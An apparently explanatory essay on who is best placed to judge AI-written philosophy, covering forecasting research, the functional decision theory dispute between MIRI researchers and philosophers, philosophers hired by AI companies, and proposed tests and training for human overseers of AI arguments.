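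The best-known evidence for generalists comes from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields. Forecasters who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range predictions in their own specialty.

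However, specialists do better on some subjects. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave about a 9 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who are mostly generalists with excellent records, gave about 2 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasting research transfers poorly to philosophy because philosophical questions have no outcomes that show who was right. Tournament organizers can identify superforecasters only by scoring thousands of people's predictions against events. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a forecast nobody could check for decades. The specialists' median answer was about 3 percent and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Tetlock's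 finding about people with one big idea may be more useful to the hospital, since the board can ask any applicant, including a philosopher, how many moral theories she takes seriously.

Some people would go further and look outside academic philosophy first. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser advises anyone with an unsolved problem to try cognitive science or the AI literature before mainstream philosophy. He thought that about 95 percent of philosophy wasn't useful to him, but he could skip past it because he had spent years studying the subject. In a blog post about why she isn't a philosopher, Catherine Brewer says she thinks philosophy-style work by non-philosophers, or outside universities, has been more useful overall. She is judging usefulness, though, and journal reviewers might judge the same work by its rigor or originality.

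### Functional decision theory

The longest public argument between AI safety researchers and academic philosophers is about how to make rational choices. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to the two leading theories. Followers of causal decision theory consider what a choice would cause, and followers of evidential decision theory consider what it would be evidence of. A follower of FDT treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure. She asks which output would have the best results, counting every place the procedure runs, including a predictor's simulation of her.

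| Case | Causal decision theory | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. | Pay, because $1 is cheaper than ruin. | Refuse, because such a blackmailer would seldom target someone who refuses. |
| Two identical prisoners choose separately. Each gets 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. | Confess, because this shortens one's own sentence whatever the other does. | Stay silent, because the other prisoner is reasoning in the same way. |
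| In a version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the million dollars is visible. | Take both boxes, because the money is already there. | Take only the million, because the predictor seldom leaves it for people who would take both. |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he calls these recommendations "insane". He thinks someone who is already facing blackmail should obviously pay the dollar, because she can't choose not to face it. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. He also writes that his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, because he is rarely convinced by published papers.

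Schwarz thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first standard. It didn't mention two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it misdescribed the theories it criticized. It also didn't explain how to work out what would happen if a procedure gave an output it mathematically can't give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the second box would contain both a million dollars and nothing. The paper had already been through one round of major revisions. Schwarz recommended another, but the editors rejected the paper.

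He also questioned whether people who follow FDT do better. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of causal decision theory.

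In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote a second critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, who wanted to understand why the two communities disagreed. MacAskill imagines the last person in the universe facing two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and a note confirms that the bomb is there. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take the left box, even though she knows it will kill her.

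Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that the choice is not bizarre when people judge it by the probabilities that define the problem. He was defending updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. Before the predictor acts, someone can compare two policies:

- always take the right box: lose $100
- always take the left box: lose the value of one's life with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴

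Even if she values her life at $10 billion, the second policy has an expected cost of only 10¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴ dollars. MacAskill doesn't dispute this arithmetic, but he thinks that a person who knows exactly what each choice will bring should take the better outcome, and that $100 is a small price for not burning to death. They disagree about whether to evaluate the choice before or after she learns where the bomb is.

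Another reply pointed out that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated person sees a bomb. If she sees none, she will sensibly take the left box, so a real person who sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor has made its rare mistake. In that version, updateless decision theory also recommends the right box. The reply shows that someone outside academic philosophy could make the kind of careful distinction philosophers value.

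MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure, though FDT relies on such facts. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators are doing the same sums if people in that country use the minus sign to mean "positive", but not if they use it as everyone else does. To judge this objection well, a person would need to know both the philosophical literature on computation and how programs work.

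### Competence or different standards

In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended FDT. The title refers to a puzzle about a man who learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If he follows causal decision theory, the other city looks safer whenever he settles on one. A man who follows FDT reasons that Death will find him in either city, so he shouldn't pay for the journey.

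The publication is evidence that academic reviewers could see merit in the theory once a philosopher had helped present it. This fits Schwarz's explanation that the earlier paper failed mainly because its presentation wasn't clear or accurate enough. But publication doesn't mean the reviewers accepted FDT, and MacAskill wrote his critique after reading a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Some of Schwarz's complaints were about competence. Yudkowsky and Soares had missed earlier work that a specialist would know, and Schwarz said they made mistakes about the rival theories. But the two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Schwarz accepted that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. Yudkowsky and Soares described FDT's lack of an account of impossible outputs as an open problem, and Demski said that FDT was partly vague by design.

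The deepest disagreement is about what a decision theory is for. MacAskill observes that causal and evidential decision theory evaluate acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to be looking for the best way for an agent to make decisions. A person could consistently think that a disposition to refuse blackmail is good, but that paying is the right act once she has been blackmailed. An AI designer may care more about the disposition, because she chooses it before any blackmailer appears. But MacAskill expects the best decision procedure for an AI to be messier than any of these theories and to depend on the AI's environment and computing power. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. If each prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma minded the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent would never be worse by her own values and would sometimes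 be better.

Neither side has persuaded the other. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* says it is a trivial calculation that successful agents refuse blackmail and take one box. In June 2026 Matthew Adelstein, who proposed the escalating ladder, argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and that the ones it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. In July 2026 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* called the debate an impasse and noted that many people think the two sides are trying to do different things. If both are trying to do the same thing, many able people still can't recognize the better theory after years of argument. That would be a problem for Adelstein's ladder, which depends on people being able to do so.

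The same misunderstanding could arise in the hospital's pig case. A philosopher might read the four pages as a claim about whether a particular experiment wrongs a particular pig, while a machine-learning researcher might read them as a proposal for a general rule. The rule could have effects that no single experiment has, such as encouraging suppliers to breed more pigs. The two could give opposite verdicts without either being mistaken, so the board should tell them which question it wants answered.

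### Whether philosophy needs practical feedback

People who build things may have another advantage over people who only reason about them. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, commented on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company. When Dai asked for examples, Leahy responded with a fuller argument for practical feedback.

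Leahy thought it more natural to ask what people can make progress on without constant contact with reality. He thought that just as physicists build particle accelerators to understand the universe, people who want to understand the human condition should found institutions, develop technology and try to persuade others. He said that raising money, debating and failing at things had taught him more about making decisions, and about his own values, than reading could have in the same time. He didn't give an example of a standard philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way.

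Leahy's argument works best for the parts of philosophy that depend on facts about people. Someone who has run a laboratory may know that staff will ignore a rule about "severe suffering" unless it comes with examples. But a company's success doesn't show that its founder's moral views are correct, since businesses have made fortunes from slavery. He partly avoids this objection because he doesn't take seriously the idea of moral truths independent of what people care about. For him, good philosophy makes people stronger and helps them improve the world. However, people who disagree about what would improve the world would then disagree about which philosophy is good.

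Dai also preferred reflection because he thought that studying metaphilosophy was less likely to do harm than any other work on AI open to him. He noted how much harm people have done in the name of good. At the hospital, learning by trial and error would mean experimenting on pigs before anyone knew whether it was wrong.

An overseer can get some useful feedback without waiting for the consequences. She could apply the principle in the four pages to 20 experiments that the hospital has already approved or rejected, and see whether it gives verdicts that the staff can state and defend. This would show whether the principle is vague or unworkable, but not whether a clear and practical principle is wrong.

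### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies have begun to hire more philosophers. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had just hired "a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) summarizes an *Economist* article reporting that companies sometimes offer jobs to philosophy students before they graduate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and IBM draw on ideas such as Socratic questioning and Kantian ethics to shape how their models reason and communicate, and to keep the models from manipulating users.

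The best-known of these philosophers is Amanda Askell, whom Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* describes as one of Anthropic's most recognizable faces. She leads the company's work on the character of its AI, Claude, and is the main author of the constitution that describes how Claude should think and behave. Her work involves deciding how a model should behave, which is a different task from judging the philosophy it writes. The hiring shows that companies find philosophers useful, but it doesn't show that philosophers judge AI arguments better than engineers do.

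Philosophers who take these jobs also have an interest in the outcome. Wired's *To Land a Job in AI, Try Reading Kant* (2026) asks whether a salary from a for-profit AI company might compromise a philosopher's research, and whether the work might create hype. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* cites Wired's Joel Khalili on how these moves arouse suspicion in universities. The greatest fear is "ethics-washing", in which a company hires philosophers to look committed to safety. The hospital's overseer could be under similar pressure, whatever her training, if the board that pays her also wants the experiments to go ahead.

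### Mixed teams

The board could hire all three applicants and let each look for the faults she is best at finding. Suppose the philosopher notices 60 percent of the serious faults in AI essays, the machine-learning researcher 50 percent and the generalist 40 percent. If they miss faults independently of one another, all three will overlook a given fault 12 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), so together they will catch 88 percent. But if the philosopher notices everything the other two notice, the team will catch only the 60 percent she would have caught alone.

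By the same arithmetic, three philosophers who each independently caught 60 percent of faults would together catch about 94 percent. A mixed team is better only if people with the same training tend to miss the same things. This is plausible because they have read the same books and learned the same habits, but nobody has measured it for AI philosophy.

More reviewers also raise more bad objections. If each of the three wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound essays, and any objection is enough to reject an essay, the team will reject about 27 percent of the sound ones. Someone therefore has to judge the objections as well as the essays.

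A little direct evidence supports mixing backgrounds. The judges of the essay contest raised different criticisms of Ruthenis's essay, and an AI safety researcher and a philosopher together published a defense of FDT in a leading journal. Of the experts in Cooper and colleagues' study, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gave the ratings closest to the main rater's. People trained outside philosophy can evidently learn to apply much the same standard, although Oesterheld has published on decision theory and helped to create the dataset. None of this evidence compares a mixed team with an equally large team of philosophers.

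How the team works may matter as much as who is on it. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave each member of a group some information that the others lacked. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, so they often missed the best choice. A mixed team could likewise overlook knowledge that only one member has. The hospital could reduce this risk by having each member write down her objections before the team meets, as Cooper and colleagues' raters scored critiques separately before discussing them.

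A majority vote could also waste that knowledge. If the philosopher thinks Salt's reply defeats the four pages and her two colleagues have never heard of it, they could outvote her without having considered the strongest objection. Before any vote, she should have to explain the reply to them, and they should have to say where they think it fails.

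## How a test of the competence could be built

Before the hospital's board appoints an overseer, it could give the applicants a test. A complete test of this kind for people is only a proposal, but researchers have already used several of its parts, mostly on AI models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected solutions to problems in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban, and recorded where the flawed ones went wrong. They included no philosophy. A test for overseers could combine eight kinds of item:

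| Kind of item | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An argument with a planted flaw | Finding an error in reasoning | Precedent: Recchia and colleagues |
| 2. Several critiques of one position | Telling strong objections from weak ones | Precedent: Cooper and colleagues |
| 3. A question about what a disputed theory implies | Following a theory without having to believe it | Precedent: DTBench, a test of decision theory |
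| 4. An obscure past dispute | Recognizing good work without knowing its reputation | Proposal |
| 5. Equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions | Fairness to views one rejects | Proposal |
| 6. Earlier items in a new order | Steadiness | Precedent: research on expert judgment |
| 7. Confused questions among sound ones | Noticing a fault in the question | Proposal, adapted from tests of AI models |
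| 8. A persuasive but bad AI argument | Resistance to fluent writing | Proposal, using material from earlier studies |

### Items with definite answers

A philosopher plants a flaw by damaging one step of a sound argument. Suppose the argument shows that an experiment makes a pig worse off. The philosopher changes the conclusion to "the experiment wrongs the pig". The new conclusion needs another premise, about when it is wrong to make an animal worse off, and both supporters and opponents of animal experiments can see that this premise is missing.

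The applicant says whether the argument is flawed and, if so, where. Recchia and colleagues scored these two kinds of answer separately. On their medical questions, a clinician correctly classified 58 percent of the solutions, but identified the same error as the reference expert in only 34 percent of the flawed ones. Experts did better when they judged explanations of whether a computer program worked, correctly classifying 92 percent of the explanations and identifying 60 percent of the errors. But when an explanation reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, they identified the fault only 26 percent of the time.

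Some of these figures may be low because experts noticed different but equally real faults. Still, the last figure points to a risk in judging philosophy, because an overseer who already agrees with a conclusion has little reason to check the argument for it. The test should therefore include bad arguments for conclusions that the applicant accepts.

An applicant could game these items by calling every argument flawed, or by listing ten faults in the hope that one is right. Examiners can prevent this by including undamaged arguments and letting her name only one fault. They also have to check the undamaged arguments for unintended flaws. In the programming set, reviewers found problems in 323 of 648 explanations that had reached the right verdict. If nobody had checked, an applicant who noticed such a problem would have lost a mark for a correct answer. An applicant might also spot a planted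 flaw because the writing style changes at that step, without following the reasoning.

Questions about what a theory implies also have definite answers. According to Epoch AI, 407 of DTBench's questions about situations like Newcomb's problem have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count toward the score. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can therefore both get full marks. In ethics, examiners could describe two populations and ask which one average utilitarianism ranks higher.

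Random guessing gets 40 percent on DTBench, so examiners should adjust the scores:

adjusted score = (raw score − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40)

An applicant who scores 70 percent is therefore only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. She could also have memorized the standard verdicts from a textbook, so the cases should be new. Since the best AI models now answer almost all of DTBench correctly, she would have to take this part of the test without the help of one.

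### Critiques that experts have rated

Most of the questions an overseer must decide have no definite answer. Examiners could test how well she weighs objections by having her rank several critiques of the same position and then comparing her ranking with ratings that experts gave after discussing their disagreements.

Examiners could score applicants with Cooper and colleagues' ranking error, which penalizes reversing two critiques more when their scores are further apart and counts a tie as half a mistake. They could leave out pairs with very similar scores, because raters often still differed by up to 0.3 even after discussion. But if they kept only the pairs with the widest gaps, nearly every applicant would do well.

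Ranking also prevents applicants from gaining by hedging. Suppose the experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and an applicant agrees with them 80 percent of the time. If she also answers with 0s and 1s, her average squared error is 0.20. If she replaces the 0s with 0.2s and the 1s with 0.8s, her error falls to 0.16, although her judgment is no better. Her ranking of the critiques is the same either way.

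An applicant could also learn to prefer longer critiques, since the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves were almost always strong. Examiners should therefore compare critiques of similar length and style. If a critique is vague, a generous reader may supply the good argument that its author only hinted at. Asking the applicant to state each critique's point in one sentence would show whether she had misread or misjudged it.

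Examiners already have some material for the persuasive but bad AI arguments. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included AI-written critiques that AI judges had rated too highly. Drucker and Mahowald have counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 accepted and most of their human raters rejected. Examiners could add arguments that fooled earlier applicants.

If all the AI arguments in the test were bad, an applicant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that sounded like an AI. The test therefore needs good arguments in the same style, which an AI system could produce by rewriting strong human ones. Examiners could give half the applicants the original wording and half the new one. If the two groups' ratings differed much, the applicants would be responding to the prose. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a similar check on AI judges, whose ratings barely changed when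 the researchers reworded the critiques.

### Partisanship and steadiness

Examiners need equally strong arguments on both sides of a question to test whether an applicant is fair to views she rejects. They could ask people with no settled view to rate many arguments about animal experiments, then keep pairs of supporting and opposing arguments with the same average rating. If an applicant who opposes the experiments gives the opposing arguments 7.5 out of 10 and the supporting ones 5.5, the 2-point difference measures her partisanship.

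The candidate might notice what the examiners are doing and give both sides the same mark. The examiners can make this harder by presenting the two arguments on different days, adding pairs in which one side is stronger, and asking for her own views weeks before the test.

An applicant may have good reasons for finding one side's argument stronger, and the undecided raters may be undecided because they missed those reasons. A difference in one applicant's marks is therefore weak evidence of bias. The evidence is better when supporters and opponents each favor their own side on the same pair of arguments, because they can't both be right about which is stronger.

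Repeating items in a new order tests something simpler, whether an applicant gives the same argument the same rating twice. Earlier experiments found that order can change philosophers' verdicts on cases, but consistency alone isn't enough, because an applicant could rate everything 5. In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that deals with this and needs no answer key:

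score = variation between different items / variation between repeats of the same item

Suppose Clara rates three arguments 2, 5 and 8, and a month later rates them 3, 6 and 9. Dev rates them 5, 5 and 6, then 5, 6 and 6. Dev's ratings change less than Clara's, but he barely distinguishes the arguments. If the score is the mean square between arguments divided by the mean square between repeat ratings of the same argument, Clara scores 36 and Dev scores 3. However, someone who rated arguments by their length would also score high, so a high score is necessary for good judgment but doesn't prove it.

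Applicants may remember their earlier answers, so examiners should leave weeks between the repeats. They could also use a check that Cooper and colleagues apply to AI models. No one should rate two claims as more likely to be true together than either is alone. The applicant might first say how likely it is that pigs can be wronged. Much later, she would say how likely it is that pigs can be wronged and that the hospital's experiments wrong them. If her second figure is higher, examiners can tell that at least one of the two is mistaken without knowing whether pigs can be wronged.

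Examiners could test whether an applicant is merely stubborn by showing her decisive objections to some of the arguments before she rates them all again. If she isn't, her ratings for those arguments should fall while the others stay roughly the same.

### Old disputes and confused questions

To test whether an applicant can recognize good work without knowing its reputation, an examiner can take an obscure dispute from an old journal, remove the names and dates, and ask which objections succeed and why. The examiner then grades the answers against how the dispute later developed.

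Examiners may mistake fashion for progress. In 1936, admirers of A. J. Ayer might have marked applicants down for treating ethics as a source of truths, but forty years later many philosophers would have marked them down for dismissing that view. Examiners should therefore score only disputes that ended in a result anyone can check, as when Alonzo Church showed that Ayer's revised verification principle still counted almost any statement as meaningful. This restriction would exclude most of philosophy's history, and the test would be much better at measuring whether applicants recognize refutations than whether they recognize promising new theories.

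An applicant may do well because she knows the history, so examiners should ask whether she recognizes each dispute and exclude any she does. They also need to avoid disputes that look easy only in hindsight. A philosopher who doesn't know the outcome could confirm that the text contains enough information to settle each dispute.

To test whether people can recognise confused questions, the examiner can write pairs of disputes that look alike. In the first dispute, two vets agree on every fact about a pig and on how to treat it, but argue about whether it is "really ill". In the second, they disagree about whether it will recover. Only the second dispute is about something the vets could investigate. Yang and Wang used a similar method on AI models when they mixed impossible engineering designs with possible ones.

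An applicant should get credit for spotting a confused question only if she explains what is wrong with it. Examiners should also report how many sound questions she dismissed, since she could catch every confused one by dismissing every question. They shouldn't tell her how many questions of each kind there are. The test questions will be easier than the confusions she meets at work, because examiners have to use cases on which competent people agree.

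### When real advances are rare

As in Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written philosophy, a judge's approval means less when good work is rare. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 arguments, and 100 of them are real advances. A judge who accepts 80 percent of the advances and 30 percent of the rest will accept 80 advances and 270 other arguments. Only about 23 percent of the 350 accepted arguments are advances.

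| Share of advances accepted | Share of other arguments accepted | Accepted arguments | Share of accepted arguments that are advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 80 + 270 | 23% |
| 100% | 30% | 100 + 270 | 27% |
| 80% | 15% | 80 + 135 | 37% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 + 9 | 90% |

Halving the judge's false acceptances raises the share of accepted arguments that are real advances to about 37 percent. This helps more than never missing an advance, because there are nine times as many other arguments as advances. For nine out of ten accepted arguments to be real advances, she would have to accept only about 1 percent of the other arguments.

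Something similar happened in Recchia and colleagues' medical set, where the researchers chose questions that an AI model usually got wrong. Of 222 solutions, 62 were correct. The clinician accepted 92 percent of the correct ones but also 56 percent of the flawed ones, so only 39 percent of the accepted solutions were correct.

A test with equal numbers of advances and other arguments would make the same judge look much better. With 500 of each, the judge in the first row would accept 400 advances and 150 others, so 73 percent of her acceptances would be right. Examiners should therefore report her two rates separately. The hospital can then combine them with its own estimate of how many of the AI system's arguments are advances:

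share of accepted arguments that are advances = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the proportion of arguments that are advances, h is the proportion of advances she accepts, and f is the proportion of the other arguments she accepts. The hospital will have to guess b, and its guess could be badly wrong.

What applicants know about b may also change how they judge. Partway through their study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the AI model got only about 20 percent of the questions right. One clinician then agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and agreed with the official answers more often. A second group of clinicians hardly changed. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not explain the whole shift. Even so, examiners should give every applicant the same information.

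Measuring how often a judge accepts bad arguments takes time. Given 60 bad arguments, a judge whose true rate of false acceptance is 30 percent will accept 18 on average, but could easily accept anywhere from 11 to 25 by chance. For a judge whose true rate is 15 percent, the range is about 4 to 14. Because these ranges overlap, the test could fail to distinguish the two judges, even though one accepts bad arguments twice as often as the other. At ten minutes an argument, these 60 alone would take ten hours.

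### When the experts share a mistake

For the rated critiques, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the experts. Suppose the experts rate 100 critiques and all get the same 10 wrong. An applicant who judges all 100 correctly will score 90, and one who makes the same 10 mistakes as the experts will score 100. If the hospital hires the top scorer, it will hire the worse judge, and if it trains overseers on the same ratings, it will teach them the experts' mistakes.

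Adding experts helps only if they make different errors. Consensus theory, a statistical method, estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of agreement, then gives the better raters more weight. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applies it to elbow X-rays. The method assumes that raters don't lean toward one diagnosis, although simulations suggest that it still works fairly well when they do. But if most raters make the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement will make them look competent, and the one person who avoids the mistake will look worse. Doctors can sometimes correct an X-ray reading after operating on the elbow, but philosophers have no such check on their ratings.

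Removing disputed items doesn't solve this. For one part of their collection, Recchia and colleagues had two reviewers examine each sentence in AI-written arguments about surgery. They excluded from scoring the 479 of 2,383 sentences (about 20 percent) that only one reviewer objected to. This gives a cleaner answer key, but it removes the cases where one expert saw something the other missed, and it doesn't remove the mistakes they both made.

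The hospital could reduce the problem by using two panels from rival traditions and scoring every applicant against each. If the panels ranked the applicants very differently, the test would be measuring loyalty to a school of thought. Examiners could also let applicants appeal by explaining in writing why the experts were wrong. A panel that didn't know the applicant's identity could then change the answer key. This would let an applicant get credit for understanding a question better than the experts, provided that they recognized her point once she had made it.

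### Testing whether the skill is separate

The test could also show whether metaphilosophical competence is a skill of its own. The same people would take three tests:

1. The judging test, with separate scores for ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind
2. A test of ethical knowledge, covering the main theories, arguments and replies
3. A general reasoning test with no philosophy in it

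Someone with a broad philosophy degree might do well in all three fields because she has studied them all. Researchers should therefore include ethicists who know little decision theory and decision theorists who know little ethics, along with machine-learning researchers and generalists. They could also give a random half of participants a short summary of the published debate with each argument. If the specialists' advantage mostly disappeared among participants who had the summary, it would come largely from knowledge that a written summary can supply.

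If the skill is general, people who judge ethics well should also tend to judge decision theory and the philosophy of mind well. Researchers have to allow for noise here. A test's reliability is roughly how closely scores on two equivalent versions of it correlate, and low reliability hides real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

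If the true correlation between two fields is 0.8 and each score has a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe only 0.48.

A correlation between fields could also come from general reasoning ability. To remove this influence, researchers calculate a partial correlation. When both judging scores have the same correlation, c, with the reasoning test, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r − c²) / (1 − c²)

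Suppose r, the correlation between the two judging scores, is 0.5. If c is 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so general reasoning explains nearly all of the relationship. If c is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.40, so something else connects the two scores. That could be a separate skill or reasoning ability that a short or noisy test missed, so the reasoning test must be long and reliable too. Researchers should make the same adjustment for ethical knowledge.

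The judging score should also predict how well people do the job of overseeing AI. To test this, each person would direct an AI system through ten assignments and decide which essays to accept. Some drafts would contain planted faults. The essays without planted faults would go to reviewers who didn't know who had overseen them. These reviewers would spend weeks looking for serious errors in the accepted essays and good work in the rejected ones. They should not be the experts who marked the judging test, or the two results could match simply because the same people's tastes shaped both.

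Researchers would then predict the trial results from ethical knowledge and general reasoning, and see whether adding the judging score improved the prediction. If the first two explained 20 percent of the differences between overseers and all three explained 25 percent, the judging score would have added 5 percentage points. They would need about 120 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of that size. They should also check the prediction on new people, because adding any score to a formula tends to improve its fit to the people used to create it.

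Several results would count against the skill's existence, or at least against its being a separate skill:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same people get very different scores when they take an equivalent test again. | The test isn't measuring a stable ability. |
| Scores in the three fields barely correlate, even after allowing for noise. | People have separate skills for separate topics. |
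| The correlation disappears after researchers adjust for general reasoning. | The supposed skill is general reasoning applied to philosophy. |
| Ethical knowledge explains the judging scores in ethics, and judging scores in other fields add nothing. | For ethical work, the hospital needs an ethicist. |
| The judging score adds nothing to the prediction of oversight results. | The skill may exist, but testing for it wouldn't help the hospital. |
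| Rewording the arguments changes who does well. | Applicants are responding to style. |

Before collecting data, researchers should decide how low a correlation would have to be to count as evidence against the skill's existence. Otherwise, someone who believes in the skill could dismiss every low correlation as noise. A small study could produce any of these results by chance, so a null result means little unless the study was large enough to detect an effect.

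### Testing whether training works

A hospital that can't find a good overseer might try to train one. To find out whether a course works, researchers could randomly assign people to take it or to spend the same number of hours reading philosophy. Both groups would take the judging test before and after, with new items each time.

Medical journals have run similar trials. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, assigned a journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or a control group. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported which errors the trial's 607 reviewers found. According to a summary by ASAPbio, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more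 likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

People who have just taken a course on bad arguments may simply become more suspicious. Suppose a trainee used to accept 80 percent of advances and 30 percent of other arguments, and now accepts 15 percent of the others. If she still accepts 80 percent of the advances, her judgment has improved. But she could also have halved her false acceptances by becoming stricter about everything. Researchers can separate these explanations with a standard measure of discrimination:

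d′ = z(share of advances accepted) − z(share of others accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Before the course, her d′ was 1.37. If she now accepts 80 percent of advances and 15 percent of the others, her d′ has risen to 1.88. If she has only become stricter, her d′ is still 1.37, and when she accepts 15 percent of the others she accepts about 63 percent of advances. In the earlier example with 1,000 arguments, she would then reject 17 advances she would previously have accepted.

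This confusion has affected research on the Bad News Game, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by producing it themselves. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with some selections of tweets, a response bias alone could make players appear to have benefited. It also cites a set of experiments in which the game raised players' trust in true items when half the items were false, but not when most were. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game improved people's ability to tell true Indian news headlines from fake ones. A course for overseers could likewise seem to work, or to fail, because of the mix of arguments in the final test.

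Trainees may also learn the examiners' habits. If the course teaches them to find planted ambiguities, they will get better at that, but it may not help them with an AI system's real mistakes. The final test should include kinds of flaw the course didn't cover, and researchers should repeat it six months later.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in which training on only 262 rated critiques cut an AI judge's ranking error on new critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. People could train on the same kind of material by rating each critique and then reading the experts' ratings and reasons. At ten minutes per critique, a person would need about 44 hours to work through 262 of them, and might not improve as much as the AI judge did.

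Researchers could teach a group using only arguments about ethics and then test them on both ethics and decision theory. If the trainees improved at both, they would have learned something more general than ethics. If they improved only at ethics, the hospital would have to train its overseer again for each new subject.
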